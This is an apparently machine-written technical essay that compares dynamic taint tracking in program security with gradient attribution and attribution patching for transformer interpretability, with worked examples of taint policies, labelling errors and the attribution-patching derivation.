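# Dynamic taint tracking compared with gradient attribution and attribution patching

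## What it means to trace influence in a program and in a transformer

Dynamic taint tracking, also called dynamic taint analysis, is a technique from computer security. An analyst attaches a mark, called a *taint label*, to some inputs of a running program, usually data that an outsider could control. The label then spreads to whatever the program computes from those inputs. Labels enter at a *source*, and the analyst checks for them at a *sink*. Security teams use the technique to detect attacks, study malware and find vulnerabilities.

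Gradient attribution and attribution patching come from research on neural networks. Both score how much an input, or some internal part of the network, influenced a particular output. Attribution patching belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internals to work out how it computes its results. The network here is a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

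Dynamic taint tracking and the attribution methods used on transformers both trace influence through a long chain of small operations, and both can report influence that is absent or miss influence that is real. Comparing them requires a common description of the chain and care with the word "influence", which can mean several things.

### A program run

Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, treat a program as a list of numbered statements that act on variables and memory cells. One of their examples has three lines:

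```
1  x := 2 * get_input()
2  y := 5 + x
3  goto y
```

With an input of 20, `x` becomes 40, `y` becomes 45, and the program jumps to statement 45. Whoever supplies the input therefore controls which statement runs next, and security analysts want to know about this kind of control.

Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, put the same picture into a mathematical form. The state of the program at any moment is a vector $x$ that lists the contents of memory and of the registers, the processor's own small storage slots. Each operation $P_i$ turns one state into the next, and the whole run is their composition:

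$$P(x) = P_N(\dots P_2(P_1(x))\dots)$$

In a program, assigning a new value to `x` overwrites the old value in that memory cell. Which operations run after a conditional jump depends on the data.

### A transformer's forward pass

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The residual stream does no processing itself, but layers communicate through it, as the statements of a program communicate through memory.

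A layer makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, which consists of several *heads* working in parallel. At position $t$, a head computes a *query* vector $q_t$ from the stream, and for each position $i$ up to and including $t$ it computes a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

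Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the exponentiate-and-normalize step is the *softmax*. The head then averages the values $v_i$ using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position $t$. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, while the information itself comes from the values.

The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary,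 and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that carries information from one position to another. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a data-flow analysis of language models on this fact. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information across positions.

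Like a program run, a forward pass is a composition of operations on a state, but it does not overwrite values or branch as programs do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information persists unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The same operations run in the same order for any text, and the architecture alone determines which earlier states can feed a later one.

### Gradients and the chain rule

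The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input. Each slope gives the rate at which the output changes when that input moves very slightly and the others stay put:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

The chain rule gives the slope of a composition. Multiply the slope of the outer function, taken at the value it actually receives, by the slope of the inner one:

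$$(f \circ g)'(x) = f'(g(x))\, g'(x)$$

In the three-line program, doubling has slope 2 and adding 5 has slope 1, so `y` changes by 2 for each unit of input. When several routes lead from an input to an output, we multiply the slopes along each route and add the products. Software for training neural networks does this automatically, using a single backward pass from the output towards the input to compute the slope of the output with respect to every intermediate value. Ordinary programs also use integer division, bit operations and branches, which have no slope in the usual sense, so Ryan and colleagues had to invent a substitute.

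### Activation patching

A slope predicts the effect of a small change. To measure the effect of an actual change, interpretability researchers make the change and rerun the rest of the model. This is called *activation patching*, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls it the gold standard for judging estimates that take less compute.

The experiment tests a *component* of the transformer, such as a head, a query, a key or a neuron. A component's activation is the value it takes in a given run. The experiment uses two matched inputs. The model shows the behavior of interest on the *clean prompt*, and the *contrasting prompt* (called "corrupted" in most papers) supplies the replacement activation. The *metric* is a single number read from the output.

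Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a pair of prompts that differ in one name. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To test a component $c$, one runs the contrasting prompt and stores the activation of $c$. Then one runs the clean prompt, overwrites $c$ with the stored activation when the computation reaches it, and lets everything downstream recompute. With $x$ for the clean prompt, $x'$ for the contrasting prompt and $M$ for the metric, the *true effect* of $c$ is

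$$\Delta_c = M\big(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x')\big) - M(x)$$

Suppose the metric is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 after patching some head. The true effect of patching that head is −2, meaning that on this pair of prompts, its clean activation added two logits in favor of "Mary". Zhang and Wang write the same quantity as $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, where $a$ is the clean activation and $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations. This form is useful because it shows the size of the change.

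One can also patch the other way, from the clean run into the contrasting run, to see what restores the answer. Nanda did this for the residual stream at each layer and position. In early layers, the information about who gave the bag was at the giver's name, and around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the last word of the prompt.

The two directions can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to explain why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a behavior needs both A and B, corrupting either one in the clean run breaks it, so the test detects both. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing, so each has a true effect of zero even though the model relies on the pair. Real transformers contain such redundancy in the form of backup heads, which compensate when another head fails. The compensation is usually partial (Heimersheim and Nanda cite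 a measurement of about 70%), so the original head's measured effect understates its importance but is not zero.

A "true effect" is therefore true only for this component, patched alone, on this pair of prompts, with this metric. The John and Mary pair cannot reveal the parts of the model that recognize that the answer should be a name, since both prompts call for one. The metric also matters, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the metric or the way of producing the contrasting prompt could change the interpretation of the results. Still, patching measures an effect rather than extrapolating it, so its result is the best available check on an estimate for the same component, prompts and metric.

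Activation patching takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by using gradients to estimate all the true effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass.

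### Three questions about influence

With these tools in hand, it becomes possible to separate three questions that the word "influence" runs together:

1. **Dependence.** Could this value depend on that input at all?
2. **Slope.** How does the output respond to a tiny change in the input?
3. **Effect.** How does the output respond to one particular large change?

If $y = \max(0, x - 10)$ and $x$ is currently 3, then $y$ depends on $x$, but its slope is zero because nudging $x$ to 3.01 leaves $y$ at 0. Replacing 3 with 15 has an effect of 5, while replacing it with 8 has an effect of 0. These results are consistent because dependence, slope and the effect of a replacement are different measures of influence. The effect depends on both the old value and the new one, so it is undefined until the replacement is specified.

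Even in a linear function, slope and effect can rank inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes two investments whose total value in ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts invested. The second has a much larger slope, but if someone puts 100 dollars into the first and 1 dollar into the second, the first contributes 105 dollars and the second 10. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a *local* attribution and the contribution relative to a baseline (here, investing nothing) a *global* one.

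Taint tracking uses labels to mark whether or not a value depends on a source. The accuracy of the labels depends on the *taint policy*, the set of rules for introducing, spreading, removing and checking them. Under the simplest rules, a label means only that the program used the source in computing the value. For example, a rule that labels the result of any operation with a labelled operand will label the result of `x - x` when `x` is labelled, even though the result is 0 for every `x`. This is *over-tainting*, labelling a value that does not depend on the source. *Under-tainting* is failing to label a value that does.

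Plain gradients give the slope of the output with respect to an activation, while activation patching measures the effect of replacing that activation with another. Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the slope by the difference between the two activations. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close to linear the function is between them, and many of the method's errors come from using a slope in place of a measured effect.

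Asking whether an output could depend on an input is much more useful for programs than for transformers. Often only a few bytes of an input file affect a given branch of a program, so a list of those bytes is informative. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the softmax gives every earlier position a weight above zero, and each token has some route to the final prediction, so the prediction could depend on every token in the prompt. Xu and colleagues face this problem in determining which parts of a prompt a model's output actually uses. They distinguish *reach*, meaning that the output visibly reflects a piece of the prompt or a decision drawn from it, from *local flow*, the sensitivity of the output to small perturbations. When a model is almost certain of its answer, there can be reach with hardly any local flow.

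### Counting the mistakes

To score a method that gives yes-or-no answers, one compares its answers with a reference. A *false positive* is reported influence that the reference does not confirm, and a *false negative* is confirmed influence that the method failed to report. *Precision* is the share of reports that are correct. *Recall* is the share of real influences that the method reported. The *F1 score* combines them:

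$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 5 bytes of a file affect a branch, and a tool flags 10 bytes, 4 of them correctly. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8, and F1 is about 0.53. F1 is below the average of 0.6 because it gives more weight to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool cannot get a high score by flagging everything. Methods that produce graded scores, such as gradients, need a cut-off before these measures apply.

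The reference used to judge a method usually comes from an intervention. Ryan and colleagues, for instance, overwrote input bytes and checked whether anything changed at the sink. Activation patching uses a similar idea, so both fields judge their methods by effects, even when the method under test was built to detect dependence.

For a security analyst, a false negative can mean a missed attack, and a false positive means wasted work. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes 433 alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent, from tools that look for bugs in code without running it. Of these alarms, 328 were false, a precision of 24%, and each took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. Inspecting the false alarms alone would take about 55 to 110 hours. Companies accept such figures because they tune their tools for recall, to avoid missing bugs. But warnings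 only help if developers act on them, and wasted hours erode developers' trust in the tool, according to the literature review *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026).

An interpretability researcher who is exploring a model can tolerate false positives more easily. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimated effect and then run activation patching on the top ones, which identifies each false positive with one more run. A false negative sits too far down the ranking to be checked, so the researcher's account of the mechanism is missing a part. Nanda therefore considers false negatives much more serious than false positives in an exploratory tool. This preference depends on checking the top-ranked components, because a researcher who infers a mechanism directly from the estimated scores will include any false positives in the published explanation.

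## How taint labels travel from source to sink, and where they go wrong

A dynamic taint tracker runs alongside a program and uses a much simpler computation to label each value the program computes. A wrong label can therefore usually be traced to one rule applied at one operation, which makes the method's mistakes easy to classify.

*Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) presented TaintCheck, one of the first such systems, as a defence against internet worms. To take over a program, an attacker has to replace a value that normally comes from a trusted source, such as the address of the next instruction, with one that comes from the attacker's input. A tracker that labels everything arriving from the network and checks every jump for a label can catch such attacks without knowing the vulnerability in advance.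 TaintCheck needed no source code. It ran the compiled program inside an emulator and inserted its own instructions before each operation that moved or combined data.

### The algorithm

Five years later, Schwartz and colleagues wrote the method down as exact rules. In an ordinary run, an expression evaluates to a value $v$. In a tracked run, it evaluates to a pair $\langle v, t\rangle$, where $t$ is T if the value carries a label and F if it does not. The tracker keeps one table of labels for variables and another for memory cells, and every entry in both starts as F.

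The taint policy supplies everything else. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the method with a policy for catching hijacked jumps:

| What the program does | Label on the result |
|---|---|
| reads input | T |
| uses a constant | F |
| copies a value, or applies an operation to a single value | that value's label, $t$ |
| combines two values | $t_1 \lor t_2$ |
| reads a memory cell | the label of the contents, $t_v$, whatever the label $t_a$ of the address |

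The symbol $\lor$ is logical OR, so the result of an addition or multiplication carries a label if either operand does. The policy also includes a check that lets the program jump only to a target whose label is F.

Here is how the policy handles the three-line program from the previous section, with an input of 20:

| Line | Statement | Computation on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x := 2 * get_input()` | $\langle 2, F\rangle \times \langle 20, T\rangle = \langle 40, T\rangle$ |
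| 2 | `y := 5 + x` | $\langle 5, F\rangle + \langle 40, T\rangle = \langle 45, T\rangle$ |
| 3 | `goto y` | the target has label T, so the machine halts |

The tracker would have stopped the program at line 3 for any input, because it propagates labels without using values such as 45. This keeps the amount of computation low, but it also explains most of the false labels, such as the one on `x - x`.

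The tracker checks a value when the program uses it, which can be some time after an attacker has corrupted it. Suppose an attacker overwrites a function's return address. The tracker labels the new address at once but halts the program only when the function finishes and tries to jump there. Halting does not undo anything the function did in the meantime, such as writing to a file or sending a message.

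### Choosing what to label and what to check

The same taint tracker can serve different purposes under different policies. TaintCheck's default source is the network, and its default sinks are jump targets and format strings, the templates that control how a program prints. An attacker who can supply a format string may be able to read or write memory. An analyst may decide to trust a configuration file and label only data from outside.

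Taint labels can also mark trusted data. In *Dytan*, Clause, Li and Orso built a general framework in which the user specifies sources, propagation rules and sinks. They tested it by rebuilding an earlier defence against SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. That defence labels the strings the programmer wrote into the code. Before a query goes to the database, a function parses it and checks that every keyword and operator consists of labelled characters. Labelling trusted data reverses the usual effects of labelling errors, so a lost label blocks a legitimate query and a spurious one may let an attack through.

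In a language such as JavaScript, much of the work happens inside built-in functions whose operations the tracker does not observe, so someone has to write a rule for each function. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small language for such rules. Its `propagate` action copies labels from arguments to results, and its `clear` action removes them. One example rule clears the label on the result of `startsWith`, which tests whether a string begins with given characters. Technically this is under-tainting, because the result depends on the string, but the tool looks for attacks such as malicious file paths, and a single yes-or-no result cannot carry a file path.

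Labels also disappear when data leaves the part of the system being tracked. If a program writes a labelled string to a file and later reads it back, the string returns without its label. Mystra's rules can store the label under the file's name and restore it when the file is read, but someone has to anticipate each way that data can leave and return.

### Where the labels are stored, and what they cost

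Trackers usually keep labels in *shadow memory*, a separate area with an entry for each location in the program's real memory. TaintCheck gives every byte a four-byte shadow entry. The entry is empty if the byte carries no label. Otherwise it points to a record containing the system call that read the data, a snapshot of the program's stack and a copy of the data. TaintCheck can also create a new record at each operation, linked to the previous one, so that after an attack an analyst can follow the links from the hijacked jump back to the network packet. To save space, the user can instead keep a single bit per byte.

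A single bit records only that some source was involved. To distinguish sources, a tracker has to store a set of labels for each value, and the OR becomes a union of sets. Dytan stores each set as a string of bits, with one bit per source. Clause and colleagues give this example, in which `a` and `b` carry separate labels:

```
w = a * 2
x = b + 1
y = w + 1
z = x + y
```

Here `y` ends up with the set {a}, `x` with {b}, and `z` with {a, b}. With sets, a tool can report which bytes of a file reached a given branch, but not how much each byte mattered. The set for `z` would be the same if the program had multiplied `a` by a million.

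The designer of a tracker must also choose how much data each label covers. Dytan labels individual bytes, because Clause and colleagues did not find that labelling bits justified the overhead. A byte-level tracker can still lose labels. On x86 processors, for example, the register `eax` contains the smaller registers `ax`, `ah` and `al`, so a tracker that treats them as unrelated will lose labels when a program writes to one and reads from another. For JavaScript objects, Zhang and colleagues keep a label for each property, so that one labelled property does not label the whole object.

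Tracking taint labels slows programs down. TaintCheck made servers between 1.5 and 40 times slower. Dytan slowed the compression program gzip by a factor of about 30 when it followed data alone and about 50 when it also followed branches, and multiplied memory use by about 240. Clause and colleagues had prioritized flexibility over speed in Dytan, and later systems slowed programs much less. In *Minemu*, Bosman, Slowinska and Bos designed an emulator specifically for taint tracking and reduced the slowdown to between 1.5 and 3 times. Shar, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built around Mystra, makes JavaScript programs on the Node.js platform 1.85 times slower.

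The lowest slowdown, about 9%, comes from propagating labels on a second machine. *HardTaint* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a tracing feature built into Intel processors to record a small selection of the monitored program's register values and branch decisions. The second machine receives this trace, deduces the remaining values from the program's code and propagates the labels. These systems ran different programs under different policies, so their slowdowns can't be ranked, but the figures do show that implementation caused much of the early slowdown.

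### Labels on values that do not depend on the source

A faster tracker with the same rules makes the same mistakes. Over-tainting of constant results, as with `x - x`, is common in real software. For example, x86 programs commonly set a register to zero by combining it with itself using exclusive or, written $a \oplus a$. Exclusive or compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so the result here is always 0, but the OR rule still labels it as tainted if $a$ was tainted.

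TaintCheck treats this instruction as a special case and removes the label, and it does the same for a register subtracted from itself. It does not recognize longer sequences with the same property. Take

```
b := a + 1
c := b - a
```

where `c` is always 1. When the tracker reaches the second line, it finds a label on `b` and a label on `a`, and nothing in the labels records that the two quantities move together and cancel. Newsome and Song accepted such errors because they only make the tracker more cautious, and they had caused no trouble in practice.

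Masking produces a similar error. Programs often use bitwise AND to keep part of a number and zero the rest. Suppose a two-byte value has an upper byte from the attacker and a lower byte from a trusted file. The mask `0x00FF` keeps the lower byte and sets the upper byte to 0, which removes the attacker's data. *HardTaint* (Zhang et al.) gives the usual rule for AND, which is to OR the two operands' labels, byte by byte if the tracker labels bytes. Under that rule, the upper byte keeps its label even though it is now 0 for every input. To drop the label, the tracker would have to check the mask's value as well as the labels.

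Small errors like these accumulate because the basic rules remove a variable's label only when the program overwrites the variable with unlabelled data. Over a long run, more and more values carry labels, and the analyst learns less from each one. Schwartz and colleagues call this *taint spread*, and they call the problem of deciding when to remove a label *taint sanitization*.

Some label removals are uncontroversial, as with $a \oplus a$, but others depend on what the analyst wants to know. A cryptographic hash turns any input into a short, scrambled number. Changing the input almost always changes that number, but nobody can practically find an input that produces a number of their choosing, so an attack detector may treat the hash as unlabelled. If the program has checked that an index lies within an array, the detector may also drop the label from the value read at that index. In both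 cases the value still depends on the input, but the policy tracks only whether an attacker can choose it. That suits an attack detector, but a programmer who wanted to know which input bytes had caused a crash would need to keep the labels.

### When the input chooses the address

Reading from memory involves two values, the address and the contents of the cell at that address, and each may carry a label. The jump policy above uses only the label on the contents. Schwartz and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this:

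```
1  x := get_input()
2  y := load(z + x)
3  goto y
```

The program uses the input `x` as an index into a table that starts at address `z`, loads the value `y` from that cell, and jumps to the address `y`. By choosing `x`, the attacker can select any cell in memory and so send the program to any address already stored there. The cell's contents didn't come from the input, so `y` has no taint label and the tracker allows the jump.

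Labelling the result if either the address or the contents carries a label, $t_a \lor t_v$, catches the attack but also raises an alarm on much innocent software. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of tcpdump, which displays network traffic. It reads the first byte of a packet, looks that byte up in a table of functions and jumps to the one that prints packets of that type. A first byte of 4, for example, selects the function that prints IPv4 packets. The tracker cannot distinguish this pattern from the attack, so every non-trivial run of tcpdump sets off the alarm. Many compilers translate a `switch` statement, which chooses among several cases, into the same kind of table.

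The label in tcpdump is correct in that where the program jumps does depend on the packet. The alarm is false because all the entries in the table are safe, which the labels don't record. A lookup can also produce a label that is itself wrong. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) describes an array with the same item at every position. Any valid index gives the same result, so the result does not depend on the index, but the address rule still labels it.

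Clause and colleagues ran Dytan on the Firefox browser while it loaded web pages and on gzip while it compressed a file, then counted the labelled bytes in memory at the end. When Dytan ignored the labels on addresses, it labelled about 40% to more than 60% fewer bytes than under its most inclusive policy. That policy served as the baseline because nobody knew which bytes truly depended on the input. Some of the lost labels must have been spurious, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

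Counting the label on an address is also called *pointer tainting*, and its use has been disputed. Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos argued that it has serious, inherent defects, produces both false positives and false negatives, and is unsuited to automatically detecting spyware such as keyloggers, which record what a user types. Software commonly converts keystrokes into characters by looking them up in a table, so a tracker that ignores addresses loses the label at the first step. Counting addresses preserves the label, but the tracker then also labels everything else the software looks up using a labelled value, and harmless programs soon appear to be handling keystrokes.

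*Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of these objections apply to malware analysis and do not undermine pointer tainting as a protection against memory corruption. In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*, Slowinska and Bos (2010) stood by their verdict on pointers, although they acknowledged in the subtitle that tainting in general has a point. The disagreement is partly about sinks. A detector of hijacked jumps checks only a few sensitive places, so it can tolerate many stray labels elsewhere. But a keylogger detector treats any label in the wrong program as evidence, so each stray label could cause a false positive.

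### Influence through branches

An input can also affect a value without entering into its computation, by deciding which statements run. Schwartz and colleagues give this example:

```
1  x := get_input()
2  if x = 1 then goto 3 else goto 4
3  y := 1
4  z := 42
```

With an input of 1, the program assigns a constant to `y` and then a constant to `z`. Only the assignment to `y` depends on the input, since the program reaches line 4 whichever branch it takes. A tracker that analyzes only this run can't distinguish the two assignments, because both assign constants after the branch and they differ only in whether they would also happen on the other path. An input of 2 causes a worse problem. The program skips line 3, so there is no assignment to `y` to label, but the old value of `y` still reveals that the input was not 1.

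Trackers that handle branches analyze the code beforehand to find where a branch's two paths rejoin. The standard rule passes the label of the branch condition to everything the program assigns before that point. Dytan also inserts dummy assignments of the form `y = y` on paths that don't otherwise assign `y`. Without the labels from branches, Dytan labelled between 20% and almost 45% fewer bytes. But the standard rule produces so many labels that few tools use it. Hough and Bell cite a debugging tool that used this rule and marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant to a failure.

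Hough and Bell's system, Conflux, narrows the rule. It follows only equality tests, such as "is this character a percent sign?", and labels only the statements that can run solely because of the test's result. It also limits how labels spread through loops. For example, when a function decodes the web-address text `%48%69%21` into "Hi!", each output character should carry only the labels of its own three input characters. But when the function finds a percent sign, it also advances its position counter. Without this limit, the counter picks up the percent sign's label and passes it to everything the function reads later, so the "!" also carries the labels of the two earlier percent signs. If the test checks a new value on each pass through the loop while an assignment keeps making the same change to the same variable, many different conditions could have led to that change, so Conflux does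 not pass the label on.

Conflux had the highest F1 score, alone or tied, in 43 of 48 tests of functions that encode or decode text, compared with 23 for ignoring branches and 3 for the standard rule. It produced spurious labels in 2 tests, compared with 45 for the standard rule. The tradeoff is that it misses some real influence. For example, software that encodes accented letters often checks whether a character falls within a range, and Conflux loses the connection because this is not an equality test. In one function that escapes text for web pages, it missed all 36 expected labels. The benchmark includes only functions that rewrite text without losing information, because Hough and Bell could not confidently determine the correct labels for other functions. The heuristics might do less well on programs that summarize or discard their input.

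### What an unlabelled output guarantees

Most trackers still ignore influence through branches. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026) presents an analysis that examines code without running it. It follows only data flow, which the paper describes as the standard scope for analyses of its type. Because such trackers leave out branches, a missing label at a sink may not prove that the source had no influence there.

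In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues treat the source as a secret value and the sink as an output that an attacker can read. The same theory covers attackers who supply the input, with the roles exchanged. The classical security condition, *noninterference*, requires that changing the secrets never changes the public output. A tracker that ignores branches cannot guarantee noninterference.

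Explicit secrecy asks for something different. Take a single run, keep the data operations it performed in the order it performed them, and discard the branch decisions. What remains is a function $f$ that turns any starting memory into a series of outputs. Now suppose an observer knows $f$, the public part of the starting memory $s_0$, and the outputs. The starting memories that the observer still has to consider possible are

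$$K_f(s_0) = \{\, s : s =_L s_0 \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{out}_f(s) = \mathrm{out}_f(s_0) \,\}$$

where $s =_L s_0$ means that the two memories agree on all public values. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every possible $s_0$ and at every point in the run, this set still contains all the memories that agree with $s_0$ on the public values. In other words, the outputs of $f$ never help the observer to rule out a secret.

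Two short programs, in which `h` is secret, show how far this is from noninterference:

```
A:  if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2;  output l
B:  if h = 0 then output h else output 0
```

Program A reveals whether `h` is zero, yet it satisfies explicit secrecy. A run with `h` equal to 0 leaves only the operations `l := 1; output l`, which produce 1 whatever `h` is, and the operations from the other branch also produce a constant. Program B always prints 0 and reveals nothing, but it fails explicit secrecy because a run with `h` equal to 0 leaves the operation `output h`, whose result varies with `h`. So neither explicit secrecy nor the absence of leaks implies the other.

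Schoepe and colleagues then prove that if a tracker follows a run from start to finish without stopping it, the run satisfies explicit secrecy. They prove this for a small programming language, with a tracker like those built into Perl and Ruby, and for an idealized processor, with tracking rules close to those of Schwartz and colleagues. The theorems cover the core rules, so the guarantee could still fail for a real tool that mishandles one of the hundreds of instructions on a real processor.

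The guarantee rules out missed leaks but not false alarms. For example, the tracker for the small language stops a program that outputs `h - h`, which is harmless. In the version for the idealized processor, the guarantee also requires a value read from memory to take its label from the address as well as the contents. A tracker that looked only at the contents could let through a program that outputs `load(z + h)`, which prints different things for different secrets. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the jump policy of Schwartz and colleagues, and anyone who wants the guarantee must accept the alarms from tcpdump.

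Schoepe and colleagues also allow for sanitization. A programmer may declare that the program releases a certain value on purpose, and the observer may then learn that value and nothing more from the data operations. Their example is a web server that logs each request after removing the user's password. The condition does not check whether the declared value is safe to release, so the program still satisfies the condition if the function that removes passwords is faulty and leaves half of one in place.

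The definition depends on a distinction between data and control that whoever applies it has to make. Every program satisfies the condition if everything counts as control, while the condition becomes a form of noninterference if everything counts as data. Schoepe and colleagues conclude that taint tracking means little for purely functional languages, in which a program only evaluates expressions and never changes stored state, because these languages have no natural division between data and control. They also note that for programs without branches, the version of their condition for simple languages coincides with noninterference.

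A transformer's forward pass has no branches, so a tracker guaranteed to catch every data flow could leave a prediction unlabelled only if changing the labelled tokens could not alter it. Ordinary attention connects the whole prompt to the prediction, so the tracker would label every prediction with every token in the prompt.

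## How gradients and attribution patching score influence

Gradient methods give each token, and each component inside the model, a signed score for its influence on the answer. These scores can separate the tokens that decided the answer from those that barely mattered, which taint labels covering the whole prompt cannot do. The methods are fast because a single backward pass, called *backpropagation*, computes all the gradients.

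### One backward pass

Backpropagation first runs the computation forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the output, one operation at a time. Take a computation with two lines:

```
u = a * b
y = u + a
```

With `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, the forward pass gives `u` = 12 and `y` = 15. The backward pass starts at `y`, whose slope with respect to itself is 1. Addition passes this slope unchanged to both of its operands, so `u` and `a` each receive 1. Multiplication passes each operand the slope of the product times the other operand, so `a` receives 4 and `b` receives 3. The two slopes for `a` add up to 5. As a check, raising `a` by 0.01 raises `y` by 0.05, which is five times as much.

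In a transformer, the backward pass starts at the metric and computes its slope with respect to every query, key, value, head output and neuron at every position. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust them, while researchers doing attribution leave the weights fixed and keep the slopes for the activations.

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, however many activations it covers. One backward pass is enough only because the metric is a single number. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) explains that a function with several outputs needs a separate backward pass for each one to fill in the whole table of slopes. Computing the slopes of every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would therefore take 50,000 backward passes, while a metric such as the difference between two logits needs one.

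A backward pass starts from one sink and computes the sink's slope with respect to every source and every value in between. Taint tracking works in the opposite direction, from sources to sinks. If the tracker stores sets of labels, one run shows which sources reach each sink.

### Gradient times input

As the two investments showed, a steep slope does not guarantee a large contribution. Multiplying each slope by the size of the input corrects for this:

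$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This method is called *gradient times input*. A token enters a transformer as a vector, so its score is a single signed number, the sum of these products over the vector's coordinates.

The score estimates how far the output would fall if the input were replaced by zero. *Occlusion* makes that replacement and measures the result. The estimate is exact for a linear function. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope is 6 and the score is $6 \times 3 = 18$, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 9.

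Zero is also a questionable replacement in a language model. A vector of zeros does not normally correspond to any token, and forcing a neuron to zero may put the model in an unfamiliar state if that neuron is never exactly zero on real text. Activation patching avoids this problem by taking the replacement from a contrasting prompt, and attribution patching uses the same replacement. *MINAR* (2026) notes that attribution patching approximates activation patching in much the same way as gradient times input approximates occlusion.

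### Deriving attribution patching

Recall that the true effect of a component is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, where $a$ is its activation on the clean prompt and $\delta$ is the difference between its activations on the two prompts. A Taylor expansion writes the patched metric in terms of quantities measured at $a$:

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \dots$$

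Here $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps the term with the slope and drops everything after it. Subtracting $M(a)$ from both sides leaves the estimate

$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\cdot\delta$$

An activation is usually a vector, so the dot means multiplying each coordinate's slope by its change and adding the products. Suppose a head's output has three coordinates with slopes (0.5, −1, 2), and the contrasting prompt changes the coordinates by (2, 1, −0.5). The products are 1, −1 and −1, so the estimate is −1. Patching this head should lower the metric by about one, which suggests that its clean activation supported the right answer.

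The slope covers every route from the component to the metric, including those through later layers, so the estimate includes indirect effects but leaves out curvature. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the whole calculation in one line of code and warns that it is unreliable where the slope is near zero.

Nanda originally patched in the other direction, from the clean run into the contrasting run. The formula is the same except that the slope is measured on the contrasting prompt and $\delta$ has the opposite sign. Kramár and colleagues measure the slope on the clean prompt, as above. Because the slopes are measured at different points, the two versions can give different sizes for the same effect, as can the two directions of activation patching.

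Because the estimate is linear, a component's estimate is the sum of the estimates for its parts. A head's score over the entire prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. True effects may not add up this way, because one head can compensate for a change in another. Nanda also warns against adding the scores of heads in different layers. An early head's score already includes its effect through later heads, so adding their scores can count the same influence twice.

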